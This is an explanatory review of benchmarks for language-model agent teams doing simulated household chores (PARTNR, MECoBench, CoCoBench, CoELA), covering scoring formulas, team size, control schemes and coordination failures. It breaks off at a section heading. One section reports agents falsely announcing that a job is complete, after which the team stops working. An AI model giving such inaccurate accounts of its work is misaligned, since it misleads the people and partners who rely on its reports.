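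The software builds each task from one of eight templates, such as setting the dinner table or putting food in the fridge, without using a language model. Each task has two to seven sub-goals. The software places the objects at random on suitable furniture, often adding a spare copy or two of an object in case one is hard to see. It then checks that everything fits and that there are enough objects, and starts again if not. The sub-goals only specify where objects should end up, so to "wash dishes" an agent just has to put them in the dishwasher.

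MECoBench's agents receive pictures from four directions, while PARTNR's planners read a text description of the house. But MECoBench's agents usually start with a list of places where each object might be, because Liu and colleagues wanted to test cooperation more than searching.

In the parallel version, every team is allowed 60 actions in total. A single agent gets all 60, while each member of a pair gets 30. A pair can therefore finish in half the time, but if it succeeds more often, the reason can't be that it was allowed more actions.

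Liu and colleagues measure how evenly the agents share the work with a formula for division of labour. Let sᵢ be the share of the completed sub-goals that agent i completed, and let n be the number of agents. Then

division of labour = (1 − Σ sᵢ²) / (1 − 1/n)

Suppose one of two agents completes 75 percent of the sub-goals and the other 25 percent. The squared shares, 0.5625 and 0.0625, add up to 0.625. The numerator is therefore 0.375 and the denominator is 0.5, which gives 0.75. The result ranges from 0, when one agent does everything, to 1, when the split is even.

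A 75/25 split gives 0.75 only by coincidence. A 60/40 split gives 0.96 and a 90/10 split gives 0.36, so small imbalances barely lower the score, but it drops quickly when one agent does nearly everything. The measure can also underrate relays. In each of the eight templates, all the objects go to one piece of furniture, which only one agent may be able to reach in the sequential version. If the agent that puts an object down at its destination gets the credit for the sub-goal, as the definition suggests, two agents could run a perfect relay and score 0.

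Liu and colleagues therefore also count failed handovers and actions in which agents get in each other's way, for example by grabbing the same object. They calculate the area under the curve of completed sub-goals over time, so a team that makes progress early scores higher than one that reaches the same result at the last moment.

### CoCoBench: one kind of coordination per task

Chen and colleagues divided CoCoBench's 897 tasks almost equally among four kinds of coordination. In 218 tasks the agents have to divide independent work, in 225 they have to follow an order, in 230 they share a tool that only one can use at a time, and in 224 they pass objects along. There are 415 tasks for two agents, 288 for three and 194 for four.

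The software builds each task from a template and generates the instruction from the same conditions that it later uses for scoring. In PARTNR, the instruction and the scoring conditions sometimes contradict each other, but that can hardly happen here. The wording is less natural as a result. A typical instruction is to put a credit card in drawer 1 and a phone in drawer 2.

Every task has to pass three checks before it enters the collection:

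1. The placement check confirms that the objects exist, that they fit where they have to go, and that they allow the necessary actions. A task that involves slicing needs something sliceable.
2. The oracle check runs a plan that the researchers wrote with full knowledge of the house. If this plan can't complete the task, they repair, regenerate or remove it.
3. The metric check scores how well that same plan coordinates the agents. A task stays in only if the score is close to the maximum.

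The metric check, which is unusual, tests whether a plan written to coordinate well gets a good coordination score. If the plan scores poorly, the task or the score is flawed, and a low score for a language model would mean little. PARTNR has no equivalent check because its scoring programs don't rate coordination. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the researchers' plan is the best one. Chen and colleagues confirmed that it was the fastest only for tasks about dividing up work, and they measured speed by counting high-level actions, not walking distance.

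CoCoBench reports the coordination score, which runs from 0 to 1, separately from success. An attempt succeeds if all the goal conditions hold in the final state, however the agents got there. For example, agents that have to load a cabinet and then close it can close it too early, reopen it, add a missing tomato and still succeed. In PARTNR, a similar mistake in the order can fail the whole task, so the two benchmarks' success rates aren't directly comparable.

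Both 2026 tests also make it easier to keep track of a partner. At each turn, the prompt includes how much of the goal the agents have met, taken from the simulator. An agent in another room can therefore learn that the potato is in the fridge without having seen anyone put it there. In PARTNR, a planner has to work out what remains from its world graph and its history.

### What the final state leaves out

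Three attempts at the shorter toys-and-cups job could go differently and still get the same score if the score is based on the final state. In the first, the robot puts away the toys and the human figure washes and shelves a cup. In the second, the human figure does everything while the robot stands in the hall. In the third, the robot carries the ball out of the toy box because its planner has lost track of the job, and the human figure has to put it back before washing the cup. All three end with both toys in the box and a clean cup on the shelf.

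Other measures can distinguish these attempts. Task offloading is zero when the robot stands in the hall, and extraneous effort rises when the ball makes a needless trip. The number of simulation steps would probably be lowest when both agents do useful work. None of these measures is enough on its own, since an attempt might be slow because of bad coordination or because a cup was hard to find.

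Checking only the final state can also miss broken rules. Chen and colleagues call a plan legal if no agent tries something it isn't allowed to do or acts before the necessary conditions are in place, for example by trying to put food into a closed cabinet. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reached the goal in 63 percent of CoCoBench tasks, but its plans were legal in only 47 percent. So in at least 16 percent of the tasks, it succeeded with a plan that broke a rule. Some of these violations may have been harmless, because a single failed attempt to use a closed cabinet makes a plan illegal, even if the agent opens the cabinet on its next turn.

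The success score can also understate how well a team cooperated. A team may take turns with the knife and keep out of each other's way, but run out of steps before slicing the last potato. It then scores 0, the same as a team whose members spent the whole attempt reaching for the knife at the same time.

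## Do two agents finish a chore faster than one?

In 2024, two agents with separate planners took longer over PARTNR's chores than one agent working alone. Chang and colleagues ran the 1,000 validation tasks using the 2024 language model Llama 3.1 70B with one agent, with a pair sharing a planner (centralised control), and with a pair planning separately (decentralised control). All the agents had oracle skills. In one set of runs they had to search for the objects, and in another the world graph listed every object's position from the start.

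| Who did the work | Simulation steps, with searching | Simulation steps, positions given |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2,519 | 1,590 |
| Centralised pair | 2,298 | 1,347 |
| Decentralised pair | 3,295 | 1,916 |

The success rate was 73 or 74 percent in all six cases. When the agents had to search, the centralised pair finished about 9 percent sooner than the lone agent, and the decentralised pair took 31 percent longer.

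The lone agent was presumably the human figure, because it completed 68 percent of the tasks that involved washing, filling or switching things on, which the robot can't do. If so, adding a robot saved a little time when one planner directed both agents, but slowed the work when each agent had its own planner.

### Why the delay points to coordination

The decentralised pair needed 43 percent more steps than the centralised pair but didn't fail more often, so the extra steps probably didn't come from misreading more instructions or mishandling more objects. The two pairs had the same language model, bodies, skills and tasks. The main difference was that each planner in the decentralised pair had to work out what its partner was doing. Some of the gap may also come from the prompts. The centralised planner's prompt includes an instruction to divide the work and use as few actions as possible,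 while the separate planners' prompt has only a suggestion to move on if the partner is already handling something.

A second worker rarely halves the time even when coordination is perfect, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, puts a limit on the gain. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then at best

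speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Two workers can finish up to 1.8 times as fast as one if 90 percent of the job can be split, but only 1.1 times as fast if 20 percent can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares this limit with the performance of language-model teams on coding and similar jobs. The teams generally gained more from extra members when more of the job could run in parallel, though the results depended on the model.

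PARTNR's centralised pair had a speed-up of 1.1, or 1.2 with the positions given. Ordering rules might partly explain why that gain was modest, but they can't explain why the decentralised pair's speed-up was 0.76. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up is at least 1, because the first worker can carry on as before even if the second has nothing useful to do. A figure below 1 means that having a partner created extra work or delay.

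Some of the extra work was extraneous effort, measured as the share of object moves that were unnecessary. This share was 4.7 percent for the lone agent, 4 percent for the centralised pair and 21 percent for the decentralised pair. Chang and colleagues report a 300 percent increase from the lone agent to the decentralised pair, though the increase calculated from these rounded figures is slightly larger. Agents repeated parts of the job because they weren't sure their partner had done them, and sometimes undid finished work.

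Unnecessary moves can't explain the whole delay. For every 100 useful moves, the lone agent made about 105 in total and the decentralised pair about 127. Split evenly, that is about 64 moves each, so the pair should still have finished well ahead. The remaining time must have gone on things this measure doesn't count, such as waiting or searching a room the partner had already searched. The pair may also have taken longer because both agents normally have to declare themselves done before an attempt ends. An agent that doesn't know its partner has put away the last cup may keep looking for it, which adds to the step count.

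### How much of the time is searching?

Giving the centralised pair every object's position cut its time from 2,298 steps to 1,347, so searching took up about 41 percent of the original time. The new time was close to the 1,261 steps taken by an expert plan, which the researchers wrote using the scoring program's own conditions. The language model's success rate was still lower, at 74 percent compared with the expert plan's 84.

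Searching also accounts for more than half of the decentralised pair's disadvantage. The pair was 776 steps slower than the lone agent when both the pair and the lone agent had to search, and about 325 steps slower when neither did. Two agents with separate planners seem to search a house inefficiently.

Having two agents helped at the start. The lone agent took an average of 1,122 steps to pick up its first object, the decentralised pair 995 and the centralised pair 684. The decentralised pair later lost its 127-step lead over the lone agent and fell behind by much more than that.

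On PARTNR's separate test set, when the agents had to search, the lone agent succeeded in 68 percent of tasks, the decentralised pair in 63 percent and the centralised pair in 56 percent. The centralised pair's time advantage shrank to about 40 steps out of 2,600, which is within the margin of error. The decentralised pair was again the slowest, at 3,353 steps. The finding that separate planners take longer therefore holds on both sets, but the benefit of centralised control is much less certain.

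Teams using a model of about the same age did save time elsewhere. *MiTa* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent assigns work to the others. In five household tasks, including washing dishes and putting away groceries, single agents running on GPT-4o were significantly less efficient than teams of two or three. Assigning the work seems to have been the hard part. Switching the ordinary members to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo added only about one step to the average task, while switching the manager added about seven. Pairs of people also finished PARTNR's tasks faster than people working alone, so those tasks leave room for a partner to help.

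### The same number of actions, shared out

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported comparing pairs of agents with lone agents, using newer models. They gave each pair the same total of 60 actions as a lone agent on MECoBench's parallel tasks and counted the successes. Paired agents could message each other, and all agents started with the usual list of possible object locations.

Of the 15 models, ten succeeded more often as a pair, two did equally well and three did worse. Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized model that takes images as well as text, rose from 58 to 75 percent in one comparison. It reached 80 percent in another comparison with the same set-up, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-5-mini rose from 91 to 92 percent, which is one more task out of 96. A model that already does well alone has little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why the larger of two InternVL3.5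 models had the biggest drop, from 83 percent alone to 72 percent as a pair.

The benefit of a second agent also depended on the number of objects. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 88 percent of the two-object tasks both alone and as a pair. With seven objects, it completed 38 percent alone and 62 percent as a pair.

Larger teams gained less and eventually did worse:

| Agents | Actions per agent | Success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Success, Qwen3-VL-32B |
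|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35% | 58% |
| 2 | 30 | 46% | 80% |
| 3 | 20 | 52% | 83% |
| 4 | 15 | 47% | 84% |
| 5 | 12 | 46% | 74% |

The smaller model did best with three agents and the larger one with four. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline beyond that to agents getting in each other's way, such as when they reach for the same object. The shared limit on actions probably contributes too. Moving one object can easily take four or five actions: walk to the room, walk to the object, grab it, walk to the destination and put it down. An agent with only twelve actions therefore has little room for mistakes. A fifth helper might do less harm in a home, where nobody limits the number of actions.

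These success rates don't show how long the work took, but the completion rate (the average share of sub-goals met) and the area under the curve of progress allow a rough estimate. If the curve runs over the 60 shared actions and the largest possible area is 1, then the average point at which the agents met a sub-goal is

60 × (completion rate − area) / completion rate

GPT-5-mini alone has a completion rate of 0.974 and an area of 0.793, which gives about 11 actions. The pair has a completion rate of 0.982 and an area of 0.776, which gives about 13 shared actions. Both agents act in every turn, so 13 actions take only six or seven turns. On this estimate, the pair needed slightly more actions than the lone agent to make the same progress, but took a little over half as many turns.

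### One planner, separate planners and bigger teams

CoCoBench, from August 2026, has no tasks for a single agent, so it can't show whether a second agent helps. It does show that success still depends on how the agents are controlled, even with recent models. Chen and colleagues ran four models on 240 tasks, with and without camera images. The average success rate was 48.0 percent with one central planner, 39.6 percent with separate planners that could send messages, and 36.7 percent with separate planners that couldn't.

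This agrees with PARTNR in favouring centralised control, but CoCoBench's central and separate planners differ in timing as well as in the information they have. The central planner chooses an action for one agent at a time, while the separate planners all choose at once from the same snapshot of the house. Two agents under the central planner can't reach for the knife at the same moment, so part of its advantage may come from taking turns. Taking turns would also make a real job slower, which a success rate doesn't measure.

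Chen and colleagues also compared team sizes using eleven models, all 897 tasks and centralised control. The average success rate was 48.8 percent for two agents, 45.8 percent for three and 43.1 percent for four. The strongest models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, changed little as teams grew, while InternVL3.5-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 16.9 percent with two agents to 7.7 percent with four.

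One planner controlled every agent in these runs, so the decline can't come from agents misjudging what their partners would do. A weak planner may lose track when it has more agents to direct. But each CoCoBench task has a fixed team size, so the larger teams did different tasks from the pairs. Some of those tasks probably involved more objects, and it's hard to tell how much of the decline comes from that.

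### Why PARTNR and MECoBench seem to disagree

PARTNR's decentralised pair was slower than one agent, yet most of MECoBench's pairs did better than one, partly because the two tests measure different things. PARTNR has generous limits, and its agents used fewer than half of their allowed planner calls on average. A partner therefore had little chance to keep an attempt from running out of time, and any effect would show up mainly in elapsed time. MECoBench has a tight limit on total actions, so a partner's effect shows up as more or fewer successes.

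This difference in counting can't be the whole explanation, because a shared budget is a harder test for a pair. PARTNR's decentralised pair took 3,295 steps to the lone agent's 2,519, and adding up both agents' steps would raise the pair's total to 6,590.

MECoBench also makes cooperation easier than PARTNR does. Its agents can send each other messages, which PARTNR's cannot, and they get a list of possible locations, which removes much of the searching. When Liu and colleagues removed the list and raised the limit to 80 actions, working as a pair instead of alone raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score only from 22 to 26 percent and GPT-5-mini's from 32 to 34 percent.

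However, neither communication nor knowing where objects are fully explains the disagreement. Without exchanging messages, a pair of Qwen3-VL-32B agents succeeded in 58 percent of MECoBench tasks, the same as one agent, though the pair was allowed only half as many turns, so a lack of communication doesn't always make a pair slow. PARTNR's decentralised pair was slower than one agent even when it knew where everything was.

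Two details of the scoring probably matter as well. A MECoBench attempt stops as soon as the job is complete, so an agent that hasn't noticed can't waste more time. MECoBench also counts a walk to another room as one action, the same as opening a cupboard, whereas a long, pointless walk in PARTNR takes many simulation steps. The MECoBench models are also up to two years newer. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference matters most.

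### Which comparison answers the practical question?

To know whether a second agent would get the table cleared sooner, a household needs to compare how long one agent and two agents take to finish at the same success rate. PARTNR makes that comparison, but with a planner from 2024. MECoBench's shared action budget is better suited to testing whether two agents get more done than one with the same number of actions. The estimate for GPT-5-mini suggests that two agents using a recent model can save time when they can talk and know roughly where to look. Showing whether they still save time when they have to search the whole house would require repeating PARTNR's comparison with recent models.

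Even PARTNR's measure, simulation steps, leaves out planning time. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) included this time in a game where agents gather resources and make tools. Each game had a real-time limit, and play advanced only when every agent had a plan. With GPT-5.4 and no messages between agents, going from three agents to six raised the average score per step from 8.2 to 9.9. But the larger teams completed only 68 steps before time ran out, compared with 100 for the smaller ones, and their total score was about 15 percent lower. The exact figures are unreliable because scores varied widely over just five games per team size, but they show how a larger team can look faster in simulated steps and still be slower in real time.

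Speed may also matter less to a household than how much work is left for the person. In PARTNR's successful attempts with separate planners, the job took longer than it would have taken the human figure alone, but the robot did about 60 percent of the sub-tasks.

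## Which kinds of coordination go wrong?

In August 2026, the strongest models on CoCoBench rarely got steps in the wrong order, hardly ever clashed over a shared tool, and usually passed objects on without trouble. Most of their failures came from dividing up independent work, which small models did well.

Chen and colleagues ran eleven models on all 897 tasks, each of which targets one kind of coordination. The table gives the success rates of seven of them, with the coordination scores in brackets:

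| Kind of task | GPT-5.6-sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 84.8% (0.90) | 78.5% (0.87) | 69.1% (0.70) | 63.1% (0.71) | 57.6% (0.71) | 33.6% (0.51) | 24.6% (0.57) |
| Dividing work | 57.3% (0.63) | 38.1% (0.50) | 78.4% (0.57) | 89.4% (0.48) | 71.6% (0.64) | 81.7% (0.66) | 95.0% (0.91) |
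| Keeping order | 90.2% (0.96) | 94.7% (1.00) | 61.8% (0.79) | 47.1% (0.71) | 3.6% (0.44) | 30.7% (0.60) | 4.9% (0.45) |
| Sharing a tool | 96.5% (1.00) | 93.9% (0.99) | 88.3% (0.96) | 75.7% (0.93) | 93.5% (0.99) | 10.9% (0.59) | 1.3% (0.73) |
| Handing on | 94.2% (0.99) | 85.7% (0.99) | 47.8% (0.45) | 40.6% (0.70) | 61.6% (0.77) | 12.9% (0.18) | 0.0% (0.18) |

Because these runs used centralised control, they show how well a model can organise a team but not how well it can predict what an independent partner will do. MECoBench, in which each agent had its own planner, partly tests this kind of prediction.

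### Dividing the work

A typical task is to put a potato and a lettuce in the fridge and turn off the light. One agent can fetch the potato while the other fetches the lettuce, and whichever finishes first can turn off the light. Coordination fails when both agents go for the same item, or when one does everything while the other does nothing.

The score compares the team's makespan, M, with M*, the makespan of a plan that the researchers wrote for the same task:

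division score = min(1, M* / M)

If the researchers' plan takes 8 actions and the team takes 12, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. If one agent does the whole job in 16 actions, the score is 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 89 percent of these tasks but scored only 0.48, so it generally took about twice as many actions as the researchers' plan.

Taken literally, the formula can give a score of 1 to a team that puts away the potato and then stops, because its makespan is short. Chen and colleagues warn that a high coordination score doesn't imply success, and this is one reason to read the score alongside success.

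The two strongest models did surprisingly badly at dividing work. GPT-5.6-sol came ninth out of eleven and Claude Opus 4.8 came last, while Qwen3-VL-8B, which completed no handoff tasks, came first. Roughly 70 percent of each strong model's failures were in tasks that required dividing work. Chen and colleagues report this reversal but don't explain it in the paper or its appendix.

Only 11 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's failed attempts included a step taken before the necessary conditions were in place, so broken rules can't account for most of them. The model didn't give up early either, since its failed attempts averaged about 38 steps (calculated from averages of 16.7 for successful attempts and 21.2 for all attempts). Yet by the end of an average failed attempt, it had met only 40 percent of the sub-goals. GPT-5.6-sol's failed attempts were similar, averaging about 33 steps and 42 percent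 of the sub-goals. These figures pool all four kinds of task, but most of the failures involved dividing work, so the typical failure of that kind was probably a long series of permitted actions that left the job less than half done.

The strong models may have scored low because they kept changing the division of work, or because something in these tasks, such as the way the software offers actions, makes sensible plans fail. The second explanation deserves some weight, because a model that can relay a phone, a pen and a book across a room should be able to get two vegetables into a fridge. The researchers' own plans complete every task, which shows that the tasks are possible but not that every reasonable plan works. Until someone examines the failed attempts one by one, the low scores are weak evidence that strong models are bad at dividing work.

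The small models' success is easier to understand because most of these tasks have no required order and nothing to share, and the prompt lists the unmet sub-goals. A planner that keeps sending some agent after the next unmet sub-goal will eventually finish the task.

Separate planners can also fail by choosing the same item at the same moment. In one MECoBench attempt, two agents each announced that they would take the wine from the coffee table, and both then tried to grab it. When this happens, the software picks one agent at random to succeed, and the other loses its turn. Liu and colleagues found such conflicts in 22.9 percent of attempts at parallel tasks, across all models and team sizes. Among pairs, the larger InternVL3.5 model had the highest rate, 21.9 percent, which may partly explain why it did worse with a partner than alone. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate reached 57.4 percent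 in teams of five.

Attempts with a grab conflict succeeded 9 percentage points less often than attempts without one. Team size and the number of objects probably explain some of that gap, since both can make conflicts and failures more likely. A conflict also does more harm in a team of five, where each agent has only 12 actions and the agent that loses the object has wasted both the grab and the walk to the coffee table.

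There don't seem to be CoCoBench scores for models newer than those in the table. The nearest substitute is *MAGMA-Bench* (October 2026), which tests robots on long tasks that change or get interrupted. GPT-6.1-SOL succeeded in 73.5 percent of its tasks with one robot and 74.3 percent with several, and it almost never mixed up which robot had which job, with an error rate of 0.09 percent. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned by the researchers, fell from 67.6 percent with one robot to 11.4 percent with several. So at least one recent strong model can direct several robots without succeeding less often, though the success rate doesn't show whether the extra robots saved any time.

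### Keeping the order

Suppose two agents have to put an apple and a lettuce in a cabinet and then close it. They can fetch the food at the same time, but the door has to stay open until both items are inside. The classic mistake is for one agent to put in the apple and shut the door while its partner is still bringing the lettuce.

The score for ordering is

order score = p × (1 − v/n)

Here n is the number of operations whose order matters, and v is the number of ordering violations. The factor p is 1 if no agent used a skill outside its role or acted before the conditions were in place at any point during the attempt. Otherwise, p is 0.5.

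With ten such operations and no mistakes, the score is 1. If one agent tries to put the lettuce into the closed cabinet, v is 1 and p drops to 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A second mistake only lowers it to 0.40. The score therefore depends more on whether an attempt has any mistakes than on how many it has.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 94.7 percent success and a score that rounds to 1.00. Kimi-K2.6 had the most uneven results. It succeeded in 93.5 percent of the tasks with a shared tool but only 3.6 percent of the ordering tasks, and the ordering tasks made up more than half of its failures. When it failed, it had met 66 percent of the sub-goals on average, more than any other model. This would be consistent with getting both items into the cabinet and then mishandling the door, which meets two of three sub-goals, or 67 percent. However, the average covers all its failures,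 so it can't confirm this explanation.

Results like Kimi-K2.6's are good evidence that keeping order and sharing tools are separate abilities. As further evidence, Chen and colleagues applied all four scoring formulas to GPT-5.6-sol's attempts and found almost no correlation between the scores (−0.10 to 0.16). This is less convincing than it looks, because GPT-5.6-sol scores close to 1 on three of the four kinds of coordination, and scores that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

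Acting too early was the most common fault in failed attempts overall. For nine of the eleven models, 57 to 95 percent of failures included at least one step taken before its conditions were met. The exceptions were GPT-5.6-sol, at 29 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8.

PARTNR gave an earlier sign that ordering was hard. Chang and colleagues broke down the 2024 success rates of Llama 3.1 70B by type of task:

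| Who did the work | Constraint-free | Spatial | Temporal | Washing, filling or switching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, separate planners | 82% | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| Pair, one planner | 84% | 85% | 59% | 66% |
| One agent | 85% | 81% | 58% | 68% |

For the pair with separate planners, the reported success rate drops by 27 percent (22 percentage points) for temporal tasks and by 20 percent (16 percentage points) for heterogeneous tasks, which include something the robot can't do.

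The bottom row of the table shows that a lone agent did just as badly on temporal tasks, losing 27 percentage points, so having a partner can't be what made them hard. The model more likely lost track of the order of the steps on its own. PARTNR's strict scoring of order probably adds to the drop.

Chang and colleagues attribute the lower success on heterogeneous tasks to the need to reason about what each agent can do. But the lone agent's success also fell by 17 points on these tasks, and unequal abilities can't explain that drop if, as is presumably the case, the agent was the human figure, which can do everything. Many of these tasks also have steps that must be done in order, such as washing dishes before shelving them, which may account for some of the drop. PARTNR's results by task type are therefore better evidence about planning than about coordination.

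### Sharing one tool

When one agent has to slice a potato and another an apple with the same knife, they have to take turns. In a successful example, the second agent needs the knife while the first is still holding it, so the planner has the first agent drop it. Coordination fails when two agents reach for the knife at the same time, when one keeps holding the knife after it finishes slicing, or when an agent keeps searching for a knife that its partner is carrying.

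The score multiplies two fractions:

sharing score = (1 − c/a) × min(1, M* / L)

The first part of the score is 1 − c/a, where a is the number of attempts to get the tool and c is the number of those attempts that collided with another agent's. The second part is M*/L, the length of the researchers' plan divided by the number of steps the team took. If the agents reach for the knife 10 times and collide twice, the first part is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If they take 30 steps and the researchers' plan takes 24, the second part is 24/30 = 0.8. The score is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

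Including the task's length in the score stops a team from getting full marks by being overcautious. If the second agent waits at the far end of the kitchen until the first has sliced everything and walked away, the agents don't collide, but the job takes longer than it should.

Five models succeeded in more than 75 percent of these tasks, while the other six succeeded in 17 percent or less. The weaker models probably failed to carry out the steps in order: find the knife, pick it up, slice, put it down, and let the next agent begin. Across all four kinds of task, conflicts over something another agent was using appeared in only 1 to 7 percent of any model's failures, which isn't surprising because the central planner moved one agent at a time.

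Cosmos3-Nano-16B, an NVIDIA model for robotic tasks, completed 1.7 percent of the knife tasks but scored 0.86 for sharing. Its attempts on CoCoBench were short, averaging about 12 steps, and a team that does very little has few chances to collide and can't exceed the length of the reference plan.

### Handing objects on

In one handoff task, one agent brings a phone, a pen and a book to a side table, and a second agent takes them from there to a desk. The two agents have to keep pace with each other. If the first agent is too fast, the side table fills up, and if it is too slow, the second agent has to wait.

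The score counts both problems against the number of successful handoffs, h:

handoff score = 1 − min(1, (o + w)/h)

where o is the number of times the table overflowed and w is the number of times an agent waited at an empty one. With four successful handoffs, one overflow and one wait, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. With four or more such problems, it would be 0. Chen and colleagues leave out attempts without a single successful handoff, so Qwen3-VL-8B's score of 0.18 describes only the attempts in which it got at least one object across.

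The models differed about as much on handoffs as they did with the knife. GPT-5.6-sol completed 94.2 percent of the tasks, while none of the five open-weight models that Chen and colleagues ran completed more than 7 percent. More models scored in the middle of the range than with the knife, with Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 completing between 40 and 62 percent.

MECoBench requires closer timing because its agents have to meet to pass an object on. Even when the agents could send messages, 23 percent of handovers failed with GPT-5.4, 32 percent with Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B, and 66 percent with Qwen3-VL-8B. A failed handover is often repairable, though, because the agents can move closer and try again. Despite failing more handovers than GPT-5.4, Gemma4-31B completed more of the tasks, 82 percent compared with 77.

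A model that does well alone can still fail at tasks that require handovers. The larger InternVL3.5 model completed 83 percent of MECoBench's parallel tasks as a single agent, but as a pair it completed only 3 percent of the tasks that required handovers. Handover tasks are harder in general, and all or nearly all models did worse on them than they had alone on parallel tasks, but few dropped this much.

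The four kinds overlap, since a handoff can also fail because of bad ordering. *Words to World* (2026) tests language models in laboratory and LEGO-building tasks. In the laboratory, one robot arm pipettes liquids and another moves the containers between instruments. When the arms act in the wrong order, the handoff between stages stays incomplete.

### Why success and rule-keeping come apart

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1 percent of attempts but produced legal plans in only 47.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 produced legal plans in 96.3 percent of attempts but succeeded in only 78.5 percent. The two rates differ because success depends only on the final state of the house, while legality depends on every step.

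A team can break a rule and still succeed if the damage is repairable, for instance by reopening a cabinet that one agent closed too soon. Qwen3.6-Plus succeeded 69.1 percent of the time, although only 56.7 percent of its plans were legal. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 24.6 and 13.0 percent.

A team can also follow every rule without finishing the task. This happened in at least 18 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts, the difference between its two figures. In some tasks, following the rules is easy on its own, because an agent could do it by moving around the kitchen without touching anything.

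Illegal plans in CoCoBench are usually not very serious. At each step, the software offers the agents a menu of actions relevant to the task, and none of the failures involved a skill that an agent had no permission to use. The violations are mostly ordinary actions at the wrong moment, and each wastes about a step. In a real kitchen, pushing a plate against a closed cabinet door could break the plate, so the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5's two figures would matter more there than in the simulator.

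### Stopping before the job is done

One failure in MECoBench falls outside the four kinds. An agent announces that everything is in place when it isn't, the others believe it, and the whole team waits until the attempt runs out. In one case, an agent reported that all the items were on the bathroom counter and the task was complete, and the team did nothing more.

Liu and colleagues found this error in 1.0 percent of attempts at parallel tasks and 1.5 percent of attempts at tasks with separate zones. They report that it lowers success by 73.7 percentage points in parallel tasks and 40.9 in the others, but these figures are the success rates of attempts without the error, because no attempt with it succeeded. Because the error is so rare, it accounts for only about 4 percent of all failures in parallel tasks and under 3 percent in the others.

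The mistake is still puzzling because the progress report in every agent's prompt contradicts the false announcement. PARTNR's planners get no such report, and Chang and colleagues saw them leave steps unfinished, among other errors.

Mistaking one object for another can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In one MECoBench attempt, an agent told the others that it had found the wineglass, then picked up a bowl and put it on the kitchen table. Its partners assumed the wineglass was taken care of and went to look for the plate and the water glass. No one brought the wineglass to the table, although each partner had acted sensibly on what it had heard.

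Agents also leave work undone after interruptions. In *MAGMA-Bench*, a recent model, GPT-6.1-SOL, made no errors in reassigning work after an interruption, but it successfully resumed the suspended work only 57.1 percent of the time. In a home, a robot with this problem might stop clearing the table to deal with a spill and then leave the remaining dishes there.

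## Does letting the agents talk help?

Many of the failures described so far, such as two agents grabbing the same bottle of wine, look preventable with a short message. In theory, exchanging complete messages without penalty can never leave a team worse off, but experiments with language models have had mixed results. Removing messages made little difference to one of the first such systems but made performance much worse in MECoBench, while adding messages in PARTNR made agents fail more often.

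### CoELA drafts a message, then decides whether to send it

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues built CoELA, short for Cooperative Embodied Language Agent, on the language model GPT-4. It has five modules:

- Perception recognises objects in the camera images and builds a map from them.
- Memory holds the map, the state of the task, what the agent last saw its partner doing, recent actions and messages, and the routines for acting.
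- Communication uses the language model to draft a message.
- Planning uses the language model to choose the next action from a list.
- Execution turns that choice into movements.

The drafted message is one of the options on the planner's list, alongside actions such as checking a cabinet. Sending it takes time that the agent could spend working, so the planner has to judge whether the message is worth the delay. In one attempt, an agent offered to search the kitchen while its partner checked the other rooms. The partner replied that it was already in the kitchen and suggested a better split, which the first agent accepted. In another, an agent found the last plate the pair needed and fetched it without telling its partner. Some messages were useless. For example, one agent told its partner to put an object into a container while the partner was already doing so.

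Zhang and colleagues tested CoELA on two sets of tasks that later researchers have often reused. C-WAH (Communicative Watch-And-Help) has ten test tasks, two for each of five chores, such as putting away groceries or setting the table. The score is the number of steps the pair needs, and sending a message takes one step. In TDW-MAT (ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport), the agents have to bring ten objects, such as apples or pens, to a bed. An agent can hold two things at once, one of which can be a basket or tray with room for three objects, so it often helps to find a container first. The score is the share of objects delivered before time runs out.

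| Team | C-WAH, steps | TDW-MAT, objects delivered |
|---|---|---|
| One conventional planner | 111 | 43% |
| Two conventional planners | 75 | 61% |
| Conventional planner and CoELA | 59 | 69% |
| Two CoELA agents | 57 | 71% |

The conventional planners use search or hand-written rules instead of a language model. Zhang and colleagues report that two CoELA agents were 49 percent more efficient on C-WAH than a single agent using one of these planners. That figure combines the benefits of a second agent and a better planner, and the table has no result for a CoELA agent working alone that would separate the two. The CoELA results also come from a single run, because GPT-4 was expensive.

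When Zhang and colleagues switched off messages between CoELA agents, they saw no significant drop in performance. The table points the same way, since CoELA did almost as well with a conventional planner as with a partner it could talk to. Removing its memory, by contrast, nearly doubled the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a message has to save more time than it takes, and that GPT-4 wasn't reliable enough at judging what its partner needed to hear. (Messages mattered more when the partner was a person.)

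A 2026 experiment on C-WAH supports that explanation. Seo and colleagues built an agent, run with GPT-4o mini, that weighs the likely value of a message against its drawbacks. It averaged 1.7 messages and 42.8 steps per task, compared with 45.4 steps when it sent no messages and 46.7 when it had to settle everything it could by asking before it acted. These differences are small for a set of only ten tasks, but they suggest that CoELA's result came from helpful messages and time-wasting ones roughly cancelling out.

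### Adding messages to PARTNR

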